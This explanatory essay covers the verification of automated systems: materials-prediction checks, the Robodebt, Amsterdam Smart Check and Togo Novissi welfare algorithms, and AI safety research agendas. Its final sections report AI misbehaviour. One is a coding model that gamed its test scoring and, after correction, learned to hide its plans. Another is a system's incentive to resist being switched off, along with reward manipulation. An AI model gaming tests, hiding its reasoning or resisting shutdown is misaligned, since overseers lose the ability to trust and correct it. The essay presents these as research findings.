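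Microsoft researchers tested their MatterGen model by having it propose a new compound, TaCr₂O₆, which chemists then made in a disordered form. Chemists had already made this disordered compound in 1971. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, presents the case as part of a wider tendency to mistake known disordered materials for new ordered ones.

*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports the synthesis of seven of 16 targets, and of two more in a different crystal form. It also discloses that three of these nine were nearly identical to structures the database already listed as synthesised, so the model had in effect seen them in training. This disclosure suggests that the A-Lab dispute has made people more careful.

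Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues applied a much stricter check in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026). They chose 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly so, used an electric arc to melt the ingredients together, and compared each X-ray pattern with both ordered and disordered candidates. They also searched the literature for earlier reports.

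Only eight of the 34 formed the predicted crystal or another ordered crystal with the same composition. Three of the eight were already known, and three were entirely new by the researchers' standard. Another ten targets apparently formed disordered variants of the predicted crystal, which the A-Lab's researchers might well have counted as successes, though the X-ray results were inconclusive for three of those ten. Arc melting may also favour disorder because it involves high temperatures and fast cooling, so some of the predicted crystals that did not form might form by another method.

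A list of predictions can still be valuable if only three in 34 lead to something new. With a perfect check, a chemist would need about 11 attempts per discovery. If, hypothetically, the check wrongly passed 5% of the failures, about two thirds of the claimed discoveries would be real. If it passed half of the failures, only about one in six would be real. Disordered crystals alone made up almost a third of the results, so a check that cannot detect disorder could easily pass a large share of the failures. Repeating the same check would not help much, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

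Better checks exist, but they require another instrument or an expert's time. For *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes* (2026), a study based on 240 syntheses, a diffraction specialist reviewed all the automated results and considered alternative explanations. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends a second, independent kind of measurement when X-ray patterns are ambiguous. Chemists cannot rely on a computer alone, as mathematicians can when checking a finished proof.

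Chemists could use calibrated confidence estimates to decide which predictions deserve that effort, and there are signs that such estimates are possible. Di Gianluca and colleagues used an existing model that estimates, from a compound's formula alone, how likely the compound is to be disordered. None of the 14 targets with a probability above 50% formed as predicted. Of the 11 targets that had a probability below 20% and also passed two calculated tests of stability, eight formed, compared with none of the other 23.

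Eight out of 11 probably overstates how well the filter would do on new targets, because the researchers chose this combination of criteria using the same 34 results. The disorder model was also trained on compounds that chemists had already made. The researchers therefore want many more experiments, and think the strongest tests would be on compositions that nobody has examined.

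## Deciding who receives public money in Australia, Amsterdam and Togo

Welfare software should be easier to verify than most medical software, because parliaments define in law who is entitled to public money, whereas nobody can define exactly how a tumour looks on a mammogram. The designers of Australia's Robodebt scheme had a law to check their software against, but they automated a rule that differed from it. Amsterdam's Smart Check had to estimate which applications contained errors, and Togo's Novissi programme had to estimate which people were poorest. These tasks were harder because no statute could settle the answers.

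### How Robodebt invented debts

Robodebt used simple automation, without machine learning. Australia's Department of Human Services devised it to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and the government launched it in 2015 as a budget measure. Software compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with the income in their tax records. To calculate someone's fortnightly earnings, the scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*, which spreads a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

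An example with invented figures shows what goes wrong. A student works for half the year, earning $1,300 a fortnight and claiming nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. Suppose the rules reduce her benefit by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight. She earned nothing while claiming, so she was entitled to every payment and owes nothing.

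Her tax record shows $16,900 for the year, which averages $650 a fortnight. The software assumes that she earned this much even when she was out of work, and calculates that each payment was too high by

0.5 × (650 − 150) = $250.

Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of $3,250. The same calculation gives the right answer for someone who earned $650 every fortnight, so a tester who tried the software only on people with steady wages would have found nothing wrong. But many people on benefits don't have steady wages. Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are especially likely to be misjudged, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

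The inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the method "patently unreliable" in the preface to her report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She also heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

Estimates of the damage differ partly because they count different things. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The present government says there were more than 500,000 victims. Some people went without food, and mothers told the commission about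 children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

A first settlement paid victims about A$112 million in 2022. It did not account for what the royal commission later uncovered, SBS reports, and the victims' lawyers appealed. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement that adds A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people have registered and would receive an average of A$3,800 if all qualify. The government expects payments to begin before the end of 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, more than all the unlawful debts it raised.

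### A correct program for the wrong rule

A programmer could have proved that Robodebt's software divided each annual income by 26 and applied the benefit formula to the result, but the debts would still have been false. Making the software more reliable would have made things worse, because the false debts came from the calculation its designers intended.

Whether verification could have helped depends on who wrote the specification. If the designers wrote it, the program met it, and the failure was one of validation. But the law already contained a better specification, and the program would have failed a check against it on the first casual worker tested. A lawyer with a few sample payslips could have done this check using only the mathematics in the example above. A better program could not have fixed the method, because many patterns of work add up to the same annual income and only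 some of them involve an overpayment.

Appeals revealed the fault years before anyone corrected it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions struck down the use of averaging, and that several oversight agencies held inquiries, while the scheme continued. Winning an appeal could clear a person's own debt, but the software kept applying the same rule to everyone else. The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. A right of appeal protects people from a faulty automated rule only if someone is required to change the rule when appeals succeed.

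### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair algorithm

The Dutch national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system.

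Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, but they can delay money that people badly need. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to take over the first screening. It hoped the algorithm would flag fewer applications and find errors in a larger share of them, saving €2.4 million a year.

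The developers took most of the precautions that experts on responsible AI recommend. They chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual facts about the applicant. The model used 15 such facts, including assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city assessed the risks to privacy and human rights, consulted outside experts and listed the model in a public register. It could not deny anyone a benefit on the basis of a high score alone. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, adds that applicants could opt out, though none did, and that staff worked through a checklist of six questions before passing a flagged application to an investigator.

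Leaving out nationality does not guarantee equal treatment, because other facts about a person may correlate with it. The model also learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up the caseworkers' prejudices along with their expertise. The city therefore had to decide what "fair" meant and then test the results.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

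| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every row but the last, where it looks biased against Dutch applicants. The city chose the measure in the second row, the *false positive share*, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

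That choice meant giving up equality on other measures. The false positive share equals the share of applicants flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. If two groups have the same false positive share but the model flags one group more often, a larger share of the flags against that group must be right. The two groups can match on every measure only if the same proportion of each needs investigating or the model makes no mistakes. The figures in the table imply proportions of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. City staff decided which applications needed investigating, and the city admitted that their labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so part of the difference may reflect bias.

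The city's analysts ran the first model on nearly a year of recent applications, and experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

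To correct the model, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse for people who had not needed it. This weakened the link the model had learned between error and anything associated with a non-Western nationality. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups almost equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not looked for.

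### The people it was meant to help

Amsterdam had a Participation Council of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, which advised the city on welfare. City staff presented Smart Check to it in late 2021. The developers changed the model in response to some of its objections, including by removing age as a factor. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

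Figures from the later live pilot, which flagged 408 of 1,582 applications, give this argument some support. If 3% of the applications were fraudulent, or about 47, then at least 361 of the flags, almost nine in ten, were for people who had committed no fraud. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common and can leave people in debt if nobody notices them early.

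Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefit system. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said its members had distrusted the project from the start and wanted to know whether it was to their advantage. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, wrote that equalising errors between migrants and others would not protect migrant women, for example. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

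### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants. But the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, describes the bias analysis as inconclusive.

The pilot's small size may explain this difference. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% gap would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. To detect a real gap of that size reliably, the city would have needed roughly four times as many applications, which would have taken well over a year to collect at the pilot's pace.

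The accounts also differ on how well the algorithm found errors. Lighthouse Reports concluded that it increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right applications. The city's evaluation, as Çapkurt summarises it, found that the algorithm selected applications more effectively than caseworkers did. The journalists' two published accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel during the pilot. If they did not, neither conclusion is based on a proper comparison.

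One clearer technical fault was in the training data. More than half of its cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A model trained on such a sample tends to overestimate how common errors are, and Smart Check flagged 26% of applications. The city could have fixed this by raising the score needed to flag an application. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

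In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. De Koning had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said the decision to stop was "a bit like no decision". Çapkurt, a legal scholar and vice-chair of the city's Personal Data Commission, objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. Her objection is good, especially since the alternative was to return to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased.

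Still, Amsterdam's decision to stop was defensible. The city had spent about €500,000 on a system that had not clearly outperformed its staff, and a correction that worked on old applications had apparently failed on new ones. It learned this after fewer than 1,600 applications, whereas the Australian government raised debts against more than 400,000 people before it stopped. The council would still have objected if the model had passed every test, because its members disagreed with the city about what the software should be for.

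### Finding the poorest people in Togo

Togo's government used an algorithm to choose who would receive emergency cash. In April 2020, soon after the first COVID-19 cases, it launched Novissi, a program that sent about US$10 to people's phones every two weeks. The government had no register of household incomes and no time to build one. It began with informal workers in and around the capital, whom it could identify from voter records, and then wanted to reach the rural poor.

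Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the method they developed with Togo's government in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They first used existing satellite-based estimates of wealth, for squares 2.4 kilometres wide, to find the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest districts. They then surveyed a sample of phone owners about their living conditions and trained a model to predict poverty from phone-use records. The government could afford to pay 29% of people in those cantons, so it paid those with the lowest predicted consumption.

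The researchers compared this with other ways of choosing the same number of people. For each method, they estimated how many of the poorest 29% it would miss:

| Method | Share of the poorest 29% missed |
|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% |
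| Random choice | 70% |
| Informal occupations, the original rule | 78% |

With 60,000 payments, the method would reach about 28,000 of the poorest people, compared with about 23,000 if the government had chosen the poorest prefectures, though it would still miss more than half of its target. The original rule reached fewer of the poorest people than random selection would have, because it was meant for workers who had lost their income in the lockdown, and they were not necessarily the poorest.

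Novissi supports the graded reading of the claim about benefits, that benefit rises with reliability. The researchers compared targeting methods of differing accuracy under the same budget and calculated that better targeting would increase welfare, on the usual assumption that a dollar matters more to a poorer person. They did not observe how families fared under each method.

The 53% probably also underestimates the share of poor people the programme missed. It covers only phone owners, and people without access to a phone could not receive the money. The survey did not measure consumption directly, so "poor" meant poor according to a formula that uses other facts about the household and captures about 48% of the variation in consumption. The model learned to predict the formula's result, and the researchers then judged the model by the same formula.

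A government with a full and current register of households would have done better. In a simulated national programme, the phone method missed 50% of the poorest people, choosing farm workers first missed 48%, and a well-calibrated formula based on such a register missed 37%. Phone records were most useful in the rural programme, where people lived in similar places and did similar work, so location and occupation were less useful for identifying the poorest.

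When the model or the phone records were about 18 months out of date, the share of payments going to the poorest people fell by 10% to 14%. In the rural programme, this would cut the share from 47% to between 40% and 42%, barely better than choosing the poorest prefectures. A government that reused the system in a later emergency without a new survey would lose most of its advantage.

### When people learn the rule

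A scoring rule can also go out of date because people find out about it. If a government pays people who make few phone calls, some will make fewer calls to qualify. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The system itself causes this kind of distribution shift, and the people who change their behaviour may simply be trying to feed their families.

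*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. In Colombia, after local officials learned how a welfare programme decided who was eligible, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. Lenders and websites often respond to manipulation by keeping their rules secret and periodically retraining their models. In the paper's simulations, this approach sometimes took a long time to settle or never did.

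Their alternative is to predict how people will react and allow for it in advance. Suppose a rule pays someone β shillings for each text she sends, and *m* extra texts cost her (c/2)m² shillings in money and trouble. She gains most by sending m = β/c extra texts. If β is 2 and c is 0.1, she sends 20 more and collects 40 shillings. If everyone did the same, the policymaker could subtract 40 from every score and lose no information. But some people can manipulate their behaviour more easily than others, so their scores rise for reasons unrelated to what the policymaker wants to measure.

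Ordinary regression picks the weight β that best fits people's behaviour before they react. The new method picks the weight that fits best afterwards. With a single behaviour, it minimises the average of

(y − β₀ − β(x + β/c))²

over people with different values of *c*. Here *y* is the quantity the policymaker wants to know, such as income, *x* is the number of texts the person would normally send, and β₀ is a constant. A large weight on texts now has a cost, because it encourages more faking. When the rule uses several behaviours, the method shifts weight towards those that are harder to fake.

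To find out which those were, the researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, though not what they said or wrote. In some weeks the participants had no reason to change their habits, while in others the app offered a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. People sent many more texts when paid to, but the number of people they called during working hours changed far less. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and averages easier than measures of variation.

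The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. The researchers also gave some participants details of the rule. When the rule was disclosed, the standard method's predictions became 23% less accurate on average, compared with about 8% for the new method.

This is good evidence that a designer can reduce manipulation without hiding the rule, but not that the rule was worth using. Even before anyone tried to fool them, the simple rules explained only about 2% of the variation in income, though they predicted overall phone activity much better. The researchers also had to pay people to manipulate their behaviour to learn how hard this was, and it could get easier as people share tricks. They collected tricks from focus groups beforehand and taught them to the participants, but people with a loan or a year's benefits at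 stake would have more reason to invent new ones.

Novissi's rural expansion was probably less exposed to gaming because the rule was new and complicated and people had little time to learn it. Aiken and colleagues warn that a simple rule based on phone spending could encourage gaming if a government used it repeatedly. In a programme for the poor, people would gain by using their phones less, so someone might put off a call about a job or a sick child. The rule could then harm the people it was meant to help, even if it remained accurate.

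A welfare agency often cannot keep its rule secret. The Dutch court that hears welfare appeals requires officials to be able to explain why they singled someone out for checks, and Çapkurt finds it unclear whether Amsterdam gave such reasons to the people Smart Check flagged. The Kenyan experiment suggests that publishing a rule need not make it much less accurate. But publication helps an applicant only if she can use the rule to show that a decision is wrong. Australian tribunals could see what was wrong with dividing a year's income by 26, but a Togolese farmer whose phone records made him look slightly too rich to qualify would have had much more trouble finding the mistake.

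## Research agendas for verified and robust AI, 2015 to 2026

In 2015, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the research priorities that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's open letter. They set out four areas of research, each addressing a different way an AI system can fail to do what people want. Later groups rearranged and expanded the list, and several were more doubtful about how much anyone could prove.

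### The 2015 priorities

The areas include verification, validation (which the paper calls *validity*), security and control. Security research aims to stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system. Control research concerns what people can do once a system is running, or in the paper's words, "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a correct proof can still produce bad results if φ is false in the real world or ψ is wrong. Russell and his coauthors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can satisfy that requirement by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Robodebt's requirements were also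 wrong. Nobody can prove that ψ is right, because there is no separate mathematical definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

One of the two main reasons the paper gives for why AI is harder to verify than ordinary software is that the designer of a robot or a car only partly understands the surroundings it will operate in. A programmer, by contrast, knows exactly what each instruction does on the machine that will run it. Engineers can avoid modelling the surroundings by proving that the system acts correctly given the information it has. However, a car proven to brake for every pedestrian it detects could still hit one it fails to detect.

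The other reason is learning. Designers use it because they don't know enough in advance, so a proof has to cover whatever the system might learn. Learning theory offers guarantees that are "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the system's error rate is below ε. If a system chooses among N possible functions and finds one that fits all its training examples, a standard result says that it needs about

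(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. A small neural network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. To guarantee an error rate below 0.1%, the formula requires about 22 billion examples. Testing one finished network to the same standard takes only about 3,000 fresh cases without a failure, because the test doesn't have to cover all the other networks that training might have produced. Both figures assume that future cases resemble past ones. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark called the sample sizes such guarantees require "prohibitively large", and the usual assumptions somewhat unrealistic.

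"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) lists questions about near-future systems under the headings of verification, validity, security and control. One verification question is whether engineers can combine guarantees about separate components into a guarantee about the whole system. A validity question is which ethical standards a machine could apply quickly enough in an emergency. The security questions include how to remove low-level software flaws and how networked systems should decide which others to trust. The control questions include how to manage the handover between a self-driving car and its driver, and which decisions a human–machine team should leave to the human.

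The paper's long-term questions concern systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. One is whether a system that rewrites itself can stay verified. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a program can't straightforwardly prove that an equally powerful successor reasons soundly. Other questions are whether a system can learn people's values by observing them, and how to stop it from manipulating its reward signal. The paper also proposes research on secure "containers" for untrusted systems. A system working on a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then finish. Another question is therefore how to build a *corrigible* system, the term researchers use for one without this tendency.

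According to the section on law, reliability alone may not bring adoption. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might still face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths.

According to the paper, there was no way in 2015 to be highly confident that a learning system would meet its design criteria in realistic conditions. The paper sets no deadlines or numerical targets, but achieving that confidence is a fair standard for judging the work done since.

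### Five challenges, with one car

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), of the University of California, Berkeley, and Stanford University, turned the verification part into a more detailed programme in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. The paper, a revision of one they first posted in 2016, starts from the three inputs a verification program needs: a model *S* of the system, a model *E* of its environment and a property Φ that the system should have. The program outputs yes if the system has the property in that environment, or no with a counterexample. All three inputs are hard to write down for AI.

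Their example is a self-driving car that must keep a minimum distance from every other object while it is moving. Some invented figures make it easier to follow. Let the minimum be 2 metres, and suppose the car travels at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), takes half a second to react and slows by 6 metres per second every second. To stop in time for a stationary object, it has to detect the object at a distance of

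0.5 × 20 + 20² / (2 × 6) + 2 ≈ 45 metres.

*Modelling the environment* is difficult because nobody can list everything that matters in rush-hour traffic. If *E* allows other drivers to do anything, the verifier will always find a crash, since a lorry could swerve into any car. Seshia and colleagues recommend working out which assumptions are enough to guarantee Φ and having the car monitor them as it drives. The calculation above assumes a dry road. If rain halves the braking force, the car needs about 79 metres to stop, so it should detect that the assumption has failed.

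*Specification* is a problem because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The researchers instead specify the behaviour of the whole car. The distance rule doesn't refer to the camera or the neural network, but it requires them to detect objects at least 45 metres away. The researchers call this rule straightforward to specify, which is too optimistic, because a car that always kept 2 metres away from everything could not park or use a narrow street, and no controller can stop a cyclist from riding up beside it. Specifying the car's behaviour is easier than specifying the network's, but somebody still has to validate the rule.

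*Modelling the learned component* is hard even if nobody retrains it, because a network has so many parameters. The researchers want simplified models that verification programs can handle, explanations of the network's outputs, and a surrounding system that accounts for the network's uncertainty. If the network gives a 90% probability that a dark patch is a shadow, the braking software should allow for the 10% chance that it is an object.

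*Computation* is a challenge because, for many systems of this kind, no algorithm can answer the yes-or-no question in every case. The researchers suggest asking for a number instead. In the example, this could be the safety margin

ρ = the lowest value, over the whole drive, of (distance to the nearest object − 2 metres).

The car obeys the rule if ρ is never negative. A program can then search for scenes that lower ρ. It can use a margin, such as 0.3 metres to spare, to decide where to look next, which it couldn't do with a bare "pass". The scenes have to be possible, resemble real traffic and vary enough to be informative. Developers can also use the failures as training data.

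The last challenge is *construction*. Ideally, engineers would build a system to satisfy Φ from the start, for example by pairing the learning program with a second program that keeps looking for violations. Seshia and colleagues thought this would be difficult or impossible for self-driving cars, so they recommended a simple, verified backup that takes over when the monitored assumptions fail. On the wet road, a car that can detect objects only 45 metres away would have to slow to about 53 km/h.

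By 2022 the same researchers had expanded their five principles to fifteen, but all five challenges remained. These challenges provide a practical measure of progress, which is whether engineers can write down *S*, *E* and Φ for a real system and whether a verifier can then return a result in a reasonable time.

### How the lists had changed by 2025

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that putting machine learning safely into physical systems requires a new engineering discipline. The committee of American experts that wrote it identified ten research gaps, only one of which concerns formal verification. The others include tools for specifying and collecting training data, ways to stop models from relying on misleading correlations, better estimates of uncertainty, and tests of whole systems where people will use them.

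The committee also proposed a standard between average accuracy and the worst case. Developers would divide a task into scenarios and estimate the harm in each. They would then train the system to keep the total risk below a fixed tolerance for every plausible mix of scenarios. Suppose a car causes 1 unit of harm per million trips in clear weather and 20 in fog. The average is 1.95 units in a city where 5% of trips are foggy, and 6.7 in a city where 30% are. With a tolerance of 3, the car is acceptable only in the first city. The committee warned that a single model built to handle every mix may be too cautious to perform well, and suggested combining robustness with adaptation in real time.

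The committee said that researchers had compared the leading methods of formal proof mostly on small collections of small images, which left verification "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception systems. It also thought it infeasible to scale existing methods up to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general models that include language models. The changes that matter most in practice, such as different weather, often don't fit a simple mathematical description of how an image may vary.

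The National Academies committee, whose work the charity Open Philanthropy funded, left security and the role of human users for separate studies. That excludes one of the four areas from 2015 and much of another. The omission is understandable in a report on engineering, but a system's value can depend heavily on its users, as when a nurse must respond to a sepsis alarm.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers general-purpose AI and came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Russell and Tegmark were on its planning committee. It sorts research into risk assessment, development and control. Development includes specification, design, verification and validation, which covers most of the 2015 list. Control now means monitoring a system in use and intervening when necessary. The largest addition is risk assessment, which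 includes tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, that were mainly a future concern in 2015.

The participants wrote that current formal verification methods could not provide strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. They suggested narrower uses, such as proving properties of AI-written code or of the software that contains an AI system. They also listed research on systems that are safe by design, including the *Guaranteed Safe AI* approach.

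Both the 2015 paper and the Singapore document quote the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who warned in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". On this view, safety is a condition for AI's benefits because people won't adopt AI without it. The rapid spread of Epic's first sepsis model is a reason to doubt this.

### What specialists would fund

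For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate the research areas they knew well from a list of 105, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents scored each area's *importance* from 1 to 5 by whether solving its problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. They scored *tractability* on the same scale by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The team multiplied the two averages, for a maximum of 25, and ranked the 76 areas with enough ratings.

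| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Monitoring language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 |
| Robustness to adversarial disturbances | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 65 |
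| Mathematical analysis of how training finds solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 76 |

The exact ranks mean little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and a single 3 instead of a 5 would have dropped it to sixth. The low rank of formal verification is a little better supported, since 11 people rated it, but the question favoured work that pays off within two years. Specialists disagreed more about verifiable and robust architectures than about any other ranked area. The ratings are also nearly two years old, and the tractability scores may no longer hold.

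The survey asked about preventing catastrophes, not about gaining benefits. A method that made sepsis alarms somewhat more accurate could save many lives and still score poorly. The researchers had too few ratings to rank any of the areas concerning fairness, or robotics and computer vision, so the survey cannot help a city like Amsterdam decide what research it needs.

| Agenda | Systems covered | Main divisions | Place of formal proof |
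|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015 | Present and future AI | Verification, validity, security, control | A central aim, where possible |
| Seshia and colleagues, 2016 | Systems with learned parts, especially vehicles | Environment, specification, learned parts, computation, construction | The goal, backed up by checks during use |
| National Academies, 2025 | Safety-critical physical systems | Ten gaps, from data to metrics | One gap in ten |
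| *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025 | General-purpose AI | Risk assessment, development, control | Not yet feasible for the behaviour of leading models |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | Mainly language models | 105 areas in 20 categories | 54th of 76 ranked areas |

### Does reliability need separate effort?

All these agendas treat reliability as a subject that needs its own research. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's work on safe and robust machine learning in 2019, questioned this division. In the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he said that machine learning and the robustness problem "are not different from each other". Developers train a system on examples, which describe only part of what they want, and then need to know whether it will do what they meant on new inputs.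 Kohli regards this as the basic problem of both machine learning and robustness.

Kohli rejects the idea that safety work slows progress, and compares it to wearing a seat belt on a drive around the world. If the chance of a serious crash is one in 100,000 per kilometre (an invented figure), the belt hardly matters for a single kilometre, but over 40,000 kilometres the chance of at least one crash is about a third. Kohli also accepted a comparison from his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, that engineers don't build a bridge and then ask a separate team to keep it from falling down. Russell expressed a similar view, writing "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI" on a slide hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019).

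Wiblin later put a summary of these views to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had skimmed the transcript. *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) reproduces his reply. Christiano agreed that making AI more capable and making it do what people want are closely linked, but he distinguished between failures that stop a product being useful and those most likely to damage civilisation's long-term prospects.

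A system that misunderstands its user's instructions is a poor product, so its developer has a strong commercial reason to fix it. Paul Christiano was more worried about very capable systems that "understand what Paul wants, but aren't trying to help Paul", which might sell well for years. He thought people who care mainly about the long term should look for problems that companies can leave unsolved and still make money. Work that simply speeds up all of AI also brings its dangers closer, and he considered its long-term effect roughly neutral.

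The two men disagreed less about methods. Christiano was enthusiastic about adversarial training and verification, both of which Kohli's team was developing. Ordinary training gives a system no information about catastrophic failures in situations it has never encountered. Developers can search for such situations, but they won't think of all of them, and Christiano saw verification partly as a response to that limit. He also thought people would more likely than not solve the problem of getting AI to do what they want, but he still put the chance of losing most of the future's value in the tens of percent.

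Much of the dispute is about whether companies will fix the failures Christiano has in mind while trying to make better products. Evidence would favor Kohli's view if, without outside pressure, failures that only deliberate testing reveals declined about as fast as the errors customers complain about. It would favor Christiano's if only the errors customers notice declined, or if research on the hidden failures depended mainly on governments and charities.

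The evidence so far is mixed on whether commercial pressure fixes short-term failures. Epic sold its first sepsis model to hundreds of hospitals, and the public learned how many cases it missed only when university researchers reported it. Evidently, commercial pressure can leave even short-term failures in place when buyers can't see them. Epic released a better model the following year, but the timing doesn't show whether the criticism was the reason.

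*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a case closer to Christiano's concern. An AI system found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and wrote "let's hack" before passing tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. Customers want code that works, so the developer had a commercial reason to correct this behaviour, as Kohli would expect. But the obvious correction made the system look better without making it more reliable, and a company under pressure to release might have stopped there.

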